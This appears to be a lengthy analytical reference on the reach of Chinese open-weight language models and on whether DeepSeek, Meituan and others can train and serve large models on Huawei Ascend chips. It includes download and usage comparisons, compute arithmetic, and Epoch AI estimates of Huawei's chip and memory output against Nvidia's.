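Many buyers accept a weaker model because it costs less. Phoenix reports list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5. List prices can mislead, though, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. CAISI compared the full cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on tasks both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

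### Why download studies disagree

Most evidence about use comes from Hugging Face's download records. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in late July 2025.

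Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without it, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than half of Llama's 476 million. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Models under ten billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all downloads in the study. China's lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from one company's small models, while its reputation for near-frontier performance comes from much larger ones.

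Hugging Face (2026) reports a lower Chinese share, 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Over almost the same months, March 2025 to March 2026, Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's sample gained about 1.05 billion of the 1.7 billion new downloads, or 62%. The difference of about 20 percentage points must come mainly from what each count includes. Hugging Face hosts models for images, speech, search and much else, and China's lead is greatest in the language models that Lambert and Brand selected.

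The lowest figure, 17.1%, comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an academic study of 851,000 models of every kind. It covers models created between August 2024 and August 2025, so it misses most of the period in which Qwen widened its lead. Its researchers also had better data, which let them count at most one download per user, per model, per day, whereas the public counter records every request for a file. They excluded downloads of models more than a year old because old software keeps fetching models that nobody uses.

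The study's treatment of uploads without a country explains the low share better than any of this. Individuals with no known affiliation account for 33.8% of downloads in the study, and international or online groups for 23.8%. Many of them upload compressed or adapted copies of other developers' models, so a download of a compressed Qwen from one of these groups does not count as Chinese. Removing both categories leaves 42.4% of the downloads, of which China has 40% and the United States 37%. These shares are almost identical to Hugging Face's, although the periods differ. Hugging Face's shares for the two countries leave only 22.5% for everyone else, so Hugging Face probably excluded many of these uploads or credited them to a country.

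| Count | Period | Models | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, cumulative | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 36% |
| Lambert and Brand, last year only | March 2025 to March 2026 | The same | 62% | 32% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | All kinds | 41% | 36.5% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, created that year | 17.1% | 15.8% |
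| The same, without uploads that have no country | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, created that year | 40% | 37% |

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that the same project also found a Chinese share of 44.2% for popular new models, against 27.9% for the United States and only 13.9% for unaffiliated users. One likely reason the unaffiliated share is so low is that the researchers sometimes trace an adapted model back to its original and credit the original's developer rather than the uploader. Both rules are reasonable, because crediting the original developer shows whose research people depend on, while crediting the uploader shows who prepared the file they run.

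China leads the United States in all these counts, but the lead ranges from about one percentage point to 30. Lambert and Brand's figures are the most relevant to the market in general-purpose language models. Their growth estimate deserves some caution because they removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months.

Chinese models also lead in derivatives. By February 2026, they accounted for 70% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data, which exclude simple repackaging and anything with five or fewer downloads. Hugging Face's larger totals include more repackaging. Its summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to Constellation Research, and Phoenix put the number above 170,000 by the end of November. These totals show which models people like to experiment with, but most derivatives probably have very few users,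 since Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

### OpenRouter and scientific papers

OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers rent many models, measures how much text models process, rather than how often they are downloaded. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%. Meta's share had fallen to zero from 37.4% a year earlier.

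These are shares of the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's zero means only that no Llama model reached the top ten. They also leave out closed models, so a 72.7% share of open-model traffic could be a small part of all AI use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its users are a limited group and its traffic is skewed towards models that are hard to rent elsewhere. A bank with a contract for GPT or Claude, for example, has little reason to use OpenRouter. The data is still useful evidence that developers who can switch models easily have moved to Chinese ones, including large models that account for few downloads.

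Scientific papers are better evidence of which models people deliberately choose. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and trained software to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then looked separately at papers that used only one family of models, because a study comparing ten models is weak evidence of which one its authors prefer.

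Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share rose to 22.0%, Llama's fell to 8.6% and DeepSeek's was 3.0%. Kimi ranked well but appeared in only 0.1%. Publishing takes time, so these papers partly reflect the models available about a year earlier, and none of them could have used Kimi K3.

After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that, among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model. Among those with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open model and 18.5% used another open model, so scientists outside China were about twice as likely to choose a Western open model as a Chinese one. Because global download counts include Chinese users, these results suggest that the counts exaggerate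 how far Chinese models have displaced American ones in the rest of the world. Businesses may behave differently, as they often care more about price.

### What download counts miss

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download Qwen once and use it to answer customers for years, as the House inquiry into Airbnb and others showed. Cloud companies keep their own copies, so thousands of their customers may count as a single download. Downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, are not counted.

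Automated fetching, by contrast, inflates download counts. Programmers set up tests that download a small model every time they change their code, and the popular inference program vLLM has routinely fetched OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anybody uses. Coding agents now add to this traffic, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The inflation is greatest for small models, and Qwen offers many of them. Lambert and Brand reply that the other measures they examined show the same trend, which makes it unlikely that automated traffic alone created China's lead. Automated traffic could still exaggerate that lead considerably.

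Download counts also exclude people who pay to use a model through its developer's own service, such as Moonshot's or DeepSeek's, and everyone who uses a closed model. Download studies therefore cannot show whether Chinese models are taking business from OpenAI or Anthropic.

This gap in the evidence is widest for the models that most worry US officials. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those above 100 billion parameters account for about 1% of all-time downloads. Most users of Kimi K3 probably rent access to it from Moonshot or a cloud company, and only those companies know how much their customers use it.

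## Whether leading models can be trained and run without Nvidia chips

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, chips it designs itself, so a leading model does not need Nvidia's chips. Amazon's Trainium chips are now good for training as well as inference, according to an October 2026 article from SemiAnalysis. But TSMC makes the chips for both companies, and both can buy the best memory on the market. Chinese developers who give up Nvidia must use weaker processors and software that far fewer people have tested. They can already run inference and do much of post-training this way. Pre-training is harder, and the best Chinese laboratories still seem to prefer Nvidia for it.

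### How DeepSeek fitted V4 to Ascend

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Within hours, Huawei announced that its newest chips, the 950PR and 950DT, could run it, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. The two chips use the same processor, but the 950PR has cheaper memory suited to processing prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory for generating answers and for training.

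V4 comes in two sizes, both mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Several design features make the models better suited to chips with less arithmetic power and memory than Nvidia's.

DeepSeek spreads its V4 model over many chips, a method called expert parallelism. Each chip holds a few of the experts, the blocks of parameters that the model chooses among. In every layer, the system sends each token's data to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and those chips do their multiplications and send back the results. Chips would waste much of their time if they waited for all the data before starting, so DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While a chip calculates for one wave, it receives the data for the next and returns the results of the one before.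 DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times where users need quick replies.

The same report works out how fast the links between chips have to be. For each token that goes to an expert in V4-Pro, the chip performs 6 × h × d operations and exchanges 3 × h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token and d is a measure of the expert's size. The chip can hide the exchange behind its calculations as long as

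C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

where C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is the bandwidth of its links. Huawei's specifications for the 950DT, as listed in 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026), work out at about 10^15 operations a second and 2 terabytes a second between chips. That is roughly 500 operations per byte, a twelfth of the limit. Real links never reach their rated speed, but the 950DT has a lot to spare. For this part of the work, at least, its weakness is arithmetic and not communication.

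The number of chips needed to run a model also depends on the number formats they support. DeepSeek stores the parameters of V4's experts in FP4, which uses four bits per number, and most of the rest in FP8, which uses eight. At half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 0.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of six 950DTs. Huawei's older 910C cannot calculate in FP8, so operators first convert the model to INT8, or eight-bit whole numbers. The documentation of SGLang, a widely used open-source inference program, describes such a version of V4-Flash. A full conversion of V4-Pro would take up about 1.6 terabytes and need at least thirteen 910Cs.

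Engineers who ran V4-Flash on older AMD chips met a similar problem. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) explains that these chips have no circuits for FP4, so they must unpack the four-bit numbers while running the model. This adds to the delays from sorting tokens among experts and synchronizing the chips. The 950 series handles both formats directly, so Huawei's newer customers avoid this work.

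V4 also needs less memory for long texts. A model stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic. This saves money on any chip, but it helps most where memory is scarce. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), describes the model as partly designed for inference on Ascend.

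### CANN against CUDA on release day

A new model runs well on a chip only once somebody has written kernels for it, the small programs that carry out each operation on that chip. DeepSeek V4 needed many new kernels because it handles long texts in a new way. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's CUDA could run them on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that V4 worked on both CUDA and Huawei's CANN from the first day. AMD's software initially produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, slower than people read. AMD's engineers then raised its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, so poor performance on the first day can be due more to missing kernels than to the chip.

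Nvidia also had trouble running V4-Pro. Its inference program, TensorRT-LLM, was written as if the model represented each token with 4,096 values, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and the program's standard settings produced corrupted output for more than a week. SemiAnalysis wrote the repair. Most people could ignore the problem because two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, already ran V4 on Nvidia's chips. Much of CUDA's practical advantage comes from the many outside developers who write alternatives and fix Nvidia's mistakes. Huawei began opening CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract similar help.

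Shan and colleagues also studied a 950DT execution trace, a record of what each part of the chip was doing as V4 generated text. An Ascend chip has one kind of core for multiplying tables of numbers, another for simpler calculations, and small general-purpose processors that determine how to divide the work. Huawei's engineers arranged for these to run at the same time. For example, the chip finishes the calculations of the shared expert, which every token uses, while it is still running the chosen experts. The trace is good evidence that CANN is a serious piece of engineering, but it doesn't show how fast the 950DT is compared with an Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis left that comparison for a later article.

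DeepSeek has since done a great deal of Huawei's software work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six of the tools it uses, including its own libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. The six also include TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels, which was developed outside DeepSeek and which DeepSeek already used on Nvidia's chips. Other developers benefit from the published code, though few could have written it. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that neither company could manage alone, because Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

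### DeepSeek's figures from live traffic

Part of DeepSeek's paid service has run on Huawei's Ascend chips since the day V4 came out. The chips were scarce at first, and DeepSeek warned that throughput would suffer until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in the second half of the year. Supply had evidently improved by December. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software behind its commercial service. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4-Flash.

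With its announcement, DeepSeek published two hours of operating data from a system of 128 Ascend 950DT cards, alongside figures for a rival it did not name (HardverFokusz.hu, *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja*, 2026).

| Per card | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new text, tokens a second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
| Writing answers, tokens a second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 |
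| Revenue an hour, in yuan | 117.9 | 318.1 | 2.7 |

The rival chip is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Zhao Yunfan (赵, 2026) infers this in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* from DeepSeek's published code. The code supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation and gives attention speeds for the B200 about three times those of the Ascend 950. If Zhao is right, DeepSeek has run its model on chips that the US government bars Nvidia from selling to China. It may have rented them in overseas data centres, which US licensing rules did not clearly cover until November 2026.

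Huawei's chip comes closer to Nvidia's in generating text than in processing prompts, as expected, since generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed matters more when many users share each fetch from memory, so Huawei's disadvantage grows with the number of users. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* puts the gap between two such cards at 7% with eight users and 64% with 256. A small company that runs a model for its own staff might therefore hardly notice the difference, while a large cloud service would face the full gap.

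Whether Ascend makes commercial sense depends on its cost. 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, calculates that an Ascend card gives a better return than the rival card if everything needed to run it costs less than 37.1% of what the rival's does. The revenue figures assume an 80% load and off-peak prices. The test lasted two hours on one type of machine, so it cannot show how often the cards fail.

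It is also unclear how many cards DeepSeek has in service. In the two-hour sample, 97.2% of the input was text that the system had already processed and stored, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The share is so high because AI agents typically resend the whole history of a task at every step. Counting the stored text, one card at full load takes in 929,600 tokens a second. 大G看科技 reports that DeepSeek's leading model handles 100 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter. With the same share of stored text, fewer than 200 cards running constantly at full load could read all of that. Writing the answers and handling busy hours would take more cards, but "substantial" traffic need not require a large fleet.

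An earlier leaked transcript gives a better idea of the number. In a private meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a fleet of this size, running mostly V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's demand at the time was probably between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day, so these chips could plausibly have handled all of it.

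Liang's ratio of four to one is a little worse for Huawei than the December figures, partly because software has improved and partly because he may have had a stronger Nvidia chip in mind. Electricity is less of a handicap than one would expect from the number of chips. In Cunningham's model, Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, whereas the older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. The main disadvantage of choosing Huawei is that an operator needs more chips, network equipment and floor space.

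### Post-training on Huawei's chips

Much of post-training is inference, because reinforcement learning consists mostly of having the model generate attempts at problems. Separate copies of the model can do this without exchanging data, so a company that serves its users on Ascend chips can use the same chips to generate attempts when traffic is low. Fine-tuning a whole model is more demanding, because the chips must compute and synchronize parameter updates at every step.

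*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes in detail how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute fine-tuned all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses the 910C. With the open-source instructions they started from, model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' rated arithmetic capacity that goes into the model's own calculations, was 11.67%.

Their measurements show where the rest went. The chips spent 52% of their working time on communication:

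- 25% on combining partial results and corrections from chips that share a task
- 19% on passing data between groups of chips that hold different layers
- about 8% on sending tokens to experts and back

Expert traffic added little overhead because Huawei's links are fast, which fits the calculation from DeepSeek's formula. The larger overheads come from splitting a model this size across so many chips during training.

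Part of the computation was also inefficient. V4 saves arithmetic on long texts by using only selected earlier passages, but the chip then has to collect data from scattered places in memory. These operations took about a quarter of the computing time, and the cores assigned to them were idle for about 90% of that time. The engineers divided the work differently, moved part of it to ordinary processors, and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the original figure.

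The training also raised V4-Pro's average score on operations research problems, such as planning deliveries or locating warehouses, from 70.16% to 77.33%. A specialist team can therefore fine-tune one of the largest open models on Huawei's older chips at a respectable speed. A team using only the standard instructions would have needed about three times as long, which is a fairer measure of how CANN compares with CUDA for an ordinary user. The institute's fine-tuning set was also small, at about 10,000 examples, whereas pre-training has to keep a cluster productive for weeks.

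### Which chips trained V4

Huawei has said that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, but not which part. It could be pre-training, or the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, which take much less compute. But in February 2026, two months before the release, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

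Both statements could be true if DeepSeek did the pre-training on Nvidia's chips and some later work on Huawei's. Both sources also have an interest in the answer, since Huawei wants customers for its chips and American officials want support for stricter controls. DeepSeek tested expert parallelism on both makes of chip, but the published results concern inference, so they don't show which chips were used for training. Cunningham concludes that Ascend chips could have done much of the post-training, but that no public evidence establishes that they were used in the initial pre-training. The December comparison with Blackwell makes the official's account somewhat more believable because it suggests that DeepSeek has access to such chips, though running a model on them doesn't show that DeepSeek trained one on them.

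Huawei's claim covers at most V4-Flash, the smaller of the two training jobs. By the usual formula, pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs for V4-Flash and about 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro, almost four times as much.

### Pre-training from R2 to LongCat-2.0

DeepSeek had earlier tried and failed to train a leading model on Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips for R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but even with their help DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower links between chips and worse software than Nvidia's.

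Huawei's own researchers had more success in the same year. In April 2025 they described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, which they trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. It uses all its parameters for every token, so the run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs. Huawei reported utilisation above 50%. A month later the company described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. Utilisation was only 30% on about 6,000 chips. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic for each token but sends more data between chips, so more of the hardware sits idle.

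The Pangu papers show that Ascend chips could finish a long training run at the time DeepSeek's R2 was failing to train on them. However, Huawei's team could ask colleagues to change the chip's software, and it used simulations to choose a model design that would suit Ascend. DeepSeek had its own design and schedule. It seems likely that in 2025 Huawei could train a large model on its chips but its customers could not yet do so.

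In an early sign of change, Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an open-weight image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware with Huawei's software. This showed that a customer could complete a product's training on Huawei's chips, though at a scale far below a leading language model. GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters, and the larger part of it started from the weights of an existing Zhipu language model.

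Many articles say the same of GLM-5, Zhipu's large language model from February 2026. No primary source supports this claim, and *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5 among models whose post-training relied on systems built for Nvidia's chips or Google's TPUs, which suggests otherwise.

The best evidence that a large model can be trained without Nvidia chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It did not name the chips, but said that they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham notes that this rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, which has at least 112. The chips were most likely Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar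 from another Chinese firm.

Meituan designed the model around these limits. It uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token, and 135 billion of its parameters form a table in which it looks up common patterns of text instead of calculating them. The engineers split the training work in six ways and grouped up to 48 machines into pods with fast internal links, which Meituan says raised throughput by about 30%. The company also says the run never had to return to an earlier saved version and had no jump in errors that it could not recover from. By this account, the training went much better than R2's, even though the chips were probably older than the 910C.

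### The arithmetic of a large training run

Meituan has not published how long the run took or how much of the chips' capacity it used, but the formula from the start of this reference gives a rough check. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens,

6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOPs

Huawei's Ascend 910B chip is usually rated at about 3.2 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, 50,000 of them perform 4.8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would finish a training run of about 10^25 operations in 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days, if nothing went wrong.

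Failures interrupt training on a cluster that size. Cunningham assumes that training progresses for between 40% and 75% of the elapsed time, and gives a central estimate of 33 days, or 1.7 million chip-days. On the rating used here, finishing in 33 days would require progress for close to 75% of the time. At 40%, the run would take about two months. The 30% utilisation figure may also be optimistic, because 50,000 chips are harder to keep synchronised than 6,000. But even a three-month run would have been practical, so Meituan's account is credible.

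The same sum for other models shows how LongCat compares:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.25 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 0.97 × 10^25 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |

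Training LongCat and V4-Pro took almost the same amount of computation, so a cluster like Meituan's could in principle have trained V4-Pro. LongCat is weaker than V4-Pro, scoring near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in third-party tests, but the difference must come mostly from data, design and post-training, none of which depends directly on who made the chips. A chip shortage can still affect them, because researchers need computing power to test ideas.

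The figure for Kimi K3 is less certain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. If the true number is twice as high, the compute estimate doubles too. Cunningham also gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs where the formula gives 2.2 × 10^25, but the difference is too small to matter here. Cunningham estimates that a run of this size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146. It would take about 81,000 chips to finish in 30 days, or 27,000 to finish in 90.

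### Why Huawei's chips fall further behind in training

By the same method, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could train a model like K3 in about five days. One GB300 would therefore replace roughly ten Ascend chips in training, although it replaces only three to five in inference.

A GB300 has about twice the memory and memory bandwidth of a 950DT, and about five times the raw arithmetic throughput. Inference depends on both memory and arithmetic, so the GB300's advantage in inference is somewhere between twofold and fivefold. Cunningham's model puts it at 2.9 to 3.3 times, close to what DeepSeek measured against an unnamed rival.

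Training depends mostly on arithmetic, so Huawei starts with a fivefold disadvantage. The chips in a cluster also have to exchange updates at every step, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Using more chips to make up for their weakness increases the number that can fail. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's advantage in practice is eight to ten times. This implies that Huawei's clusters lose another 40% to 50% of their output, compared with Nvidia's, to idle time and interruptions.

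This estimate comes from a model rather than a side-by-side test of the two systems, and it is the least certain of the ratios. It suggests that better kernels and fewer failures could recover much of the lost output, as the Shenzhen engineers did when they tripled their utilisation. But it also suggests that software improvements cannot bring the ratio much below five unless Huawei also makes a more powerful chip.

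### What a full programme would take

Before the final training run, a laboratory trains small experimental versions of the model and compares designs and datasets. Afterwards, it does the post-training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total computing power used. Developing a model like Kimi K3 on 950DTs would then take at least 12 million chip-days, or 50,000 chips for about eight months. Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of this class, available for much of a year, could support a mostly domestic programme.

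Other Chinese firms, including Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and Baidu's chip business Kunlunxin, also make accelerators, so Huawei would not have to supply all the chips. Their products use different software, number formats and interconnects, so a developer cannot easily combine them in one large training run. But they can handle experiments, evaluations, fine-tuning and inference, which leaves Huawei's Ascend chips free for the main run. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore already assign separate jobs to different makes of chip. Google's experience with TPUs suggests that a company does best when it designs its models, software and chips together, and no other Chinese chipmaker has a partnership as close as Huawei's with DeepSeek.

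DeepSeek intends to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its next generation of models, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that a historic opportunity to replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones had arrived. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, and perhaps by 2027.

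Success by DeepSeek would mean more than LongCat did, because DeepSeek's models compete near the top of the open-weight field and the company has already failed at this once. At 30% utilisation, and with the chips making progress three-quarters of the time, 16,000 Ascend 950s could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months. But a run the size of K3's would take the same chips nearly five months, and DeepSeek also needs chips to serve its users. It will want many more, and Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and that each one is less powerful.

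## How much computing power China can produce

Huawei's two disadvantages multiply, because total output is the number of chips made times the performance of each chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators. In H100-equivalents, that comes to

Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 880,000

Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million

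Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it reaches only 6%.

Epoch AI also gives a much lower figure, about 1%, for what Huawei could make each year through 2028 if all its chips used Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 4% figure counts every chip Huawei can finish in 2026 with any memory it can get, including stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, so the 1% figure is a better guide to what China's own industry can sustain.

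### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI reached its estimate of 1.5 million chips by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. CXMT is China's largest memory maker, and XMC is a smaller one.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
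| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the last column, a 950 equals half an H100 and a 910C equals 0.76 of one, so the total is slightly lower than Epoch AI's. Only the 240,000 chips in the third row use Chinese HBM, and their combined computing power is about half a percent of Nvidia's.

The HBM stockpile will soon run out. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks, but about a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so Huawei uses ten for each working 910C and, by the same reasoning, five for each working 910B. Making 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs by the end of 2025 would have consumed 7.6 million stacks, leaving enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because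 Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this model. They rest on sudden jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sell restricted memory to China, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. But smuggled HBM accounts for only about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips.

Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage of HBM, apparently by using LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory. At the start of 2026, CXMT could make very little HBM but already produced LPDDR in large quantities. A photograph that apparently shows the chip supports this account, because the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, 128 gigabytes, but reads it at half the speed, so Huawei sells it for reading prompts, where slow memory does less harm, and saves its HBM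 for the 950DT.

### How fast Chinese HBM can grow

Factories measure capacity in wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will be putting 30,000 wafers a month into HBM production by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. The estimates rise to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

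Most of the 2026 growth in CXMT's HBM production comes too late for that year's chips, because CXMT reaches its higher rate only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for these two delays cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. If both assumptions were wrong, Huawei could make about 720,000 more 950DTs, but its total would still be only 5% to 6% of Nvidia's.

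Huawei's main chipmaker, SMIC, is less of a constraint for now, even though it has to manage without the best lithography machines. The share of dies that come out without a fatal defect is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes as an illustration a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, would work 18% of the time, and one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950, would work 35% of the time. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies when it moved from TSMC's factories to SMIC's.

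At that yield, a wafer gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s, since each uses two. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced production to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for 1.5 million Ascend 950s a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other firms' AI chips, and its true yields are unknown, but this estimate has a large margin for error, while the estimate for memory has almost none.

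### The shift from memory to chip performance

By 2028 Huawei should have much more Chinese memory, but Nvidia will be getting more out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI separates the two effects by writing the gap in output as

gap = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of computing power per gigabyte)

These are its median estimates for Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
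|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

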